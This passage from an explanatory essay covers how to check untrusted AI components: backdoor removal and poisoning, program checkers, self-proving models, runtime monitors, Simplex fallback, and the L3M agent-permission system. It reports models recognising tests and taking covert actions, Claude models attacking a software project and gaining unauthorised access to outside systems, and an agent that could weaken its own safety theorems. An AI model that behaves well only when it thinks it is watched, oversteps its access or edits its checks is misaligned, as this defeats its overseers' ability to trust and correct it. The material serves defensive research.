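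In the same year, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest version works when the correct answers follow a linear rule. Suppose the correct answer for x is the last two digits of 3x, but a backdoor makes the network output 0 when x is 17. Instead of running the network on 17, we pick a random number, say 40, and run it on 57 (17 + 40) and 40. The network outputs 71 and 20, and the difference is 51, the correct answer for 17.

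Each question on its own is random, so the attacker can't arrange for the network to be wrong on the ones we ask. If the network is wrong on 1% of all inputs, this method fails at most 2% of the time, and repeating it with other random numbers reduces the risk further. But the method needs the correct answers to have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for several such structures, including linear and polynomial rules, but nobody knows of one for "the order people really need".

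An attacker who can only mislabel training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples can install a backdoor, the model has in effect learned which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. If the triggers follow a pattern too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

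The defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples labelled as triggers. Such examples are rarely available at a real gate, and anyone who has them already knows about the backdoor. The theorem is more useful after an attack, when investigators want to find out what else would trigger the backdoor.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test without an attacker causing it to. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models which were tests. Given a random example of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

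Recognising a test can change what a model does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was in a test and more common if it didn't. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

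The UK AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty in 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour could come from better training, from recognising the test, or both.

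A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. These cases are hard to interpret because an attack on a simulated target may be what the test requires. They also show that a developer can lose track of which tests are isolated. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

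Looking inside a model can help show whether it behaves well because it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, the model behaved worse in some cases. This is stronger evidence than the model's own account, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, and they can't tell how much recognition remains.

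### How a developer argues that its model is safe

Since nobody can prove that a large model is safe, developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if something were wrong.

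An argument like this can be reasonable, but its parts are less independent than they look. If models recognise tests, the tests of the current model become less informative, and so does the good record of earlier models, which rests partly on similar tests. Two proof checkers that share a bug have the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the argument's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

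The company also uses its own models for some of the checking. The later search for cybersecurity incidents used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and the *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Using models lets the company check far more material than people could read, but it puts a trained component in the trusted base. Demski and Garrabrant warn against designs that work only if one part of a system can outsmart another, and having a model check its more capable successor may be such a design.

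METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about whether the model recognized tests, which it thought could weaken the evidence that the model was aligned. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the newer argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

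The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR states that no conclusions changed during the company's review. Any reviewer also lacks agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks reflect safe behaviour or training that taught models to do well on them.

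Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A system that keeps improving itself can't rely on that reason for long, because each successful update makes the next version more capable.

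## Checking outputs and limiting effects when the component cannot be verified

Even a backdoor that no efficient test can find does harm only when the component gives a bad answer and something acts on it. A gate that can't verify a component can therefore check each answer before anyone uses it, or limit what a bad answer can do. Neither method needs a proof about the component or access to its weights.

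### Checking a product without recomputing it

Suppose an untrusted component multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and returns a grid C as the answer. Repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In 1979, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check:

1. Choose a column r of 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
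3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

If C is correct, the columns always match. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times (Raskhodnikova 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). That takes 3 million multiplications of numbers, so 20 trials take about 60 million, or 6% of what starting again would take.

A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the component returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

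| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The wrong number is in the second column of C, so the check finds it only if the second digit of r is 1. When C contains several wrong numbers, their effects can cancel, but only for some choices of r. If every digit of r is fixed except the one for a wrong number's column, switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that number's row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. A single trial therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

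This bound holds for every wrong answer, including one chosen by an attacker, which a statistical test on sample inputs does not guarantee. However, the component must commit to C before the gate draws r, because if it knew all 20 columns in advance, it could construct a wrong answer that passes every trial. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a longstanding challenge to reduce the need for randomness while keeping the check faster than multiplication.

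### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, studied such checks in general. A *program checker* for a function f receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute f, and it may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, the checker must approve the answer P(x) if P is correct on every input, and reject it if P(x) is wrong. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, either verdict is acceptable.

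One example is a program that decides whether two graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them) are the same apart from the names of their points. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a "yes" is easy to check if the program also supplies the matching between the points.

When P answers "no", meaning that graphs G and H do not match, it gives no evidence to inspect, but the checker can still test the answer. It picks G or H at random, randomly renames the points of that graph, and runs P to test whether the result matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program says "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they match, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so P's answer agrees with the checker's choice only half the time. A wrong "no" therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

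### Correcting a program that is usually right

A program checker can reject a wrong answer but cannot correct it. For some functions, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to recover the right answer from a program that is sometimes wrong. Their method uses the same splitting technique that removes some backdoors, and adds a vote and a test.

Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, applies it to remainders. Suppose P should give the remainder after division by 7, but is wrong on up to one input in eight. To find the remainder for 100, we split 100 at random into two numbers, say 37 and 63, run P on both, and add the results: 2 + 0 = 2. (If the total is 7 or more, we subtract 7. The random numbers come from a fixed range that wraps around, so that each is equally likely.)

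P is wrong on at least one of the two random numbers with probability at most 2 × 1/8 = 1/4, so each round gives the right answer with probability at least 3/4. The most common answer over 166 rounds is therefore wrong with probability at most one in a million.

The method also needs evidence that P is wrong on no more than one input in eight. A self-tester picks random pairs x and y and counts how often P(x) + P(y) disagrees with P(x + y). A program that always outputs 0 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to an input adds 1 to the remainder. With about 13,000 random pairs and 500 of these simpler checks, the tester passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 432 and fails one that is wrong on at least one in eight, with a one-in-a-million chance of error in either case. It may pass or fail a program whose error rate is between those two limits.

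Both the corrector and the tester assume that P's answers do not depend on earlier questions. A trained component with a memory could receive 37 and then 63, infer that the real question was about 100, and deliberately give a wrong answer. The gate should therefore run each question on a fresh copy of the component.

### Models that prove their answers

A model can also learn to supply the evidence itself. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions. It must have only a small, known probability of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the input and however powerful the model. The rate at which the model proves its right answers is an average over typical inputs.

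One test of this idea used greatest common divisors. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide that result, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer.

A small transformer trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time for numbers up to 10,000. After training on examples that included proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the share proved to 78.3%, while training on the intermediate steps of the calculation instead raised it to 96.0%. A gate that accepted only proved answers from the 60.3% model would accept no wrong answers, but it would reject nearly two in five of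 the right ones.

According to Amit and colleagues, rewarding a model when an automatic verifier accepts its output is now a widely used way to train large language models. This training can make a model more accurate, but the guarantee for a particular answer comes from running the verifier on that answer. If a developer runs the verifier only during training, users still have to rely on the model's average accuracy.

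Conventional software can supply such evidence too. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a specification. This model checker certifies its answers in an exchange with a verifier. A gate could use such a tool without depending on the search being correct.

### Answers that have no cheap check

Some claims have no known quick check. A program can easily add up the length of a delivery route, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every map, that the route is the shortest. A program also can't check an answer if nobody can state what would make it right, as with "the order people really need".

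In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study tasks that depend on many human judgements or on entries in a large database. Their example is a long legal contract written by an AI, in which a person would have to judge every passage. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method can check all such tasks efficiently. For example, if the question is whether the number of unfair passages is odd, changing one judgement reverses the answer, so a verifier can't safely skip any.

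Checking takes little work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. Suppose that fraction is 1%. If the AI has misreported more than 1% of the judgements, checking 459 at random will expose at least one false report with 99% probability, whether the contract has 10,000 passages or 10 million. The rest of the protocol confirms that the AI combined the judgements correctly.

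Chen and colleagues consider this condition natural because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every judgement being correct means little. That is reasonable for an overall grade but less suitable for safety, because a dishonest author could make a contract bad with a single ruinous clause.

Another approach is to have two AI models debate the answer in front of a person. This can work for tasks where a single model can't prove its answer efficiently, but the models must be equally capable and one of them must be truthful.

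### What a monitor can enforce

Checking answers is not enough if the component acts directly, for example by deleting files. A monitor can watch each action and stop the program before a forbidden one. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. A run that violates such a property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. The monitor has to recognise that step in time and be able to prevent it.

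"Never deletes a user's file" is a safety property. No gate can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a user's file, but a monitor can halt a program that tries to delete one.

The requirement that every job eventually runs is not a safety property, because a monitor can never be sure that the program has violated it. However long a job has waited, it might still run later. Halting the scheduler would not enforce the requirement either, because the waiting job would then never run.

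Secrecy is also hard for a monitor to enforce, because the monitor observes only one run, and whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as "no network access after reading a private file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

### Handing control to a simpler program

Halting doesn't help much when inaction is also harmful. A scheduler that stops a minute before a deadline will miss it. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex for such cases. An unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simple verified controller is ready to take over. A verified switch transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

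For our scheduler, the simple controller can be the old earliest-deadline rule. Suppose the scheduler starts one job a second, jobs A and B must both start within two seconds, and job C must start within ten. If the network chooses C first, only one of A and B can start on time, so the switch has to override the network immediately.

The general condition is that, for every whole number t, no more than t waiting jobs have to start within the next t seconds. While this holds, the earliest-deadline rule can start every waiting job on time. Before each start, the switch checks whether the network's choice would leave the condition true one second later. If not, the switch starts the job with the earliest deadline instead, which always keeps the condition true.

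This is safer than the simpler rule of starting any job within an hour of its deadline. If 4,000 jobs must start by noon and the scheduler can start one per second, a rule that takes over at 11 o'clock has time for only 3,600 of them. New arrivals can still miss their deadlines, since no rule can start ten jobs that arrive with one second left. The proof must assume a limit on arrivals, or the scheduler must refuse jobs that it can't fit in.

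Simplex works only if the simple controller can continue safely. An agent that edits files can restore the old versions, but it can't recall an email it has sent.

### L3M: new tools without new permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that runs agents and limits what they can do, even when they write their own tools. Its developers wrote it in Lean so that they can prove theorems about the code that actually runs. They assume that a malicious web page or file has taken control of the language model, and try to limit the damage.

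A person writes a grant, which lists what an agent may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. A token for network access, for instance, lists the websites the agent may contact. Every operation that accesses files, the network or another program requires the right token, and ordinary code cannot make one.

An agent might write a tool that counts unfinished tasks in a set of files. Lean gives every program a type, which describes what the program takes in and returns. In L3M, the type also limits the program to the kinds of operation it declares, such as reading files. If the code tries to contact a website without declaring network access, Lean rejects it. If the code declares network access, L3M offers the tool only to an agent that already has the network token, so writing the tool gives the agent no new permissions.

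A program can also cause effects indirectly. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) distinguishes permission, a direct right to use something, from authority, which includes getting another part of the system to use it. For example, a program without network access might start an agent that has it. L3M prevents this by not giving a new agent any permissions its parent lacks, except access to the parent's own work and messages. But an agent can normally send messages to its parent, which may have wider permissions, so it could still persuade the parent to do something it couldn't do itself.

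*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes controls for another agent system, proves that authority comes only from the original grant or a later verified one. The proof follows the chain of steps to show that no ordinary step can add authority. It also shows that a single route around the final check breaks the guarantee, even if the system protects every other route.

### What the theorems rest on

Each of L3M's main theorems comes with a list of what it assumes and leaves out. One of them depends on Git, the version-control system in which L3M stores its records:

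| Guarantee | What it depends on or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | The theorem covers the text of the path; L3M checks links when the tool runs |
| A new agent's permissions stay within its parent's when it starts | A person may widen them later |
| A new tool directly uses only approved operations | Lean's processing of the source code and L3M's links to the operating system must be correct |
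| L3M can restore a file after a recorded edit | Git must return the data it stored |
| A tool with irreversible and unbounded effects always goes to review | The theorem assumes the default settings and doesn't cover the quality of the review |

An agent further down the tree can have permissions missing from the first agent's recorded grant, because each agent also receives access to its parent's own files and messages, which the grant doesn't list. It is natural to assume otherwise, and writing precise theorems exposed the error. Eisenach and colleagues proved a counterexample and then a corrected theorem.

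L3M's developers argue that its separate checks work together, but they haven't proved it and have no theorem about a whole session. No theorem rules out harm from malicious Lean code while L3M loads it. If an agent works on L3M itself, a change that makes a theorem false won't build, but the agent could weaken the theorem to suit the change. The developers therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specifications.

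Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from misusing the ones it has. An agent that must act on bug reports from strangers, for example, could receive one that contains hostile instructions. Eisenach and colleagues suggest giving the report to a separate agent that has no access to the project or the network, and passing only "yes", "no" or "unclear" back to the first agent. A hostile report can still make the answer wrong, but it can't give the first agent new instructions.

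### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Configuration | Success rate within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
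| L3M with only reversible or bounded tools | 27.0% |
| The same, without agent-written tools | 24.3% |

The second and third rows show how the restrictions affected performance. The restricted agents' success rate was about two-thirds that of the unrestricted agents, but the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. The developers think the gap between Claude Code and unrestricted L3M exists mainly because they haven't tuned L3M. Agent-written tools raised the success rate by the equivalent of about one task, so the experiment gives little evidence that they are useful.

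In another comparison, a second model reviewed every command. The success rate barely changed, but the agents and reviewers together made roughly 85% more model calls per attempt. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. The developers treat this review as an extra precaution because the reviewing model can also be wrong.

### Checking plans against a model of the world

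L3M can stop an agent from contacting a forbidden website, but it can't determine whether an email to a permitted address will ruin a business. A proof that rules out such harm has to include the world outside the computer. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only with proofs that it meets human specifications. AI could do the hard work of finding the proofs, and a simple program could check them, as in proof-carrying code.

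In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty.

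Suppose a proof shows that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm if the world model is accurate. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall bound is about 1.0001%, roughly 10,000 times weaker than the proof's bound. Improving the model could lower the overall bound much more than improving the proof, which would hardly change it.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Dickson argued that for the most worrying threats, nobody has a detailed enough model or can measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. For example, it is feasible to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces any sequence on a particular list, but proving that it never produces anything harmful to people would require a model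 of how any possible sequence could affect the human body. Dickson also pointed out that physical equipment can wear out or be tampered with, so someone has to keep inspecting it after the proof is finished.

These objections are strongest against promises of certainty about open-ended situations. But a world model doesn't have to predict everything. An engineer doesn't need to predict traffic to prove that a bridge will hold any load up to a stated limit. Similarly, a model of an electricity grid could allow for a range of possible demand, and a monitor could switch to a simpler controller if demand went outside that range. This approach still doesn't cover events that the designers never thought to include or measure.

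Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with verification in time. AI has since made software proofs much easier to produce, as Ebner's JavaScript engine shows, but the modelling problem remains. The engine's first proof missed a real fault because the model of the processor left out the instruction cache, even though people had designed and documented that processor.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on guaranteed safe AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. L3M, from September 2026, is a much smaller example of the idea in working software. Its assumption that Git returns the data it stored is a world model, and the developers state what observations would prove it wrong. They can do this because they know exactly what Git is supposed to return.
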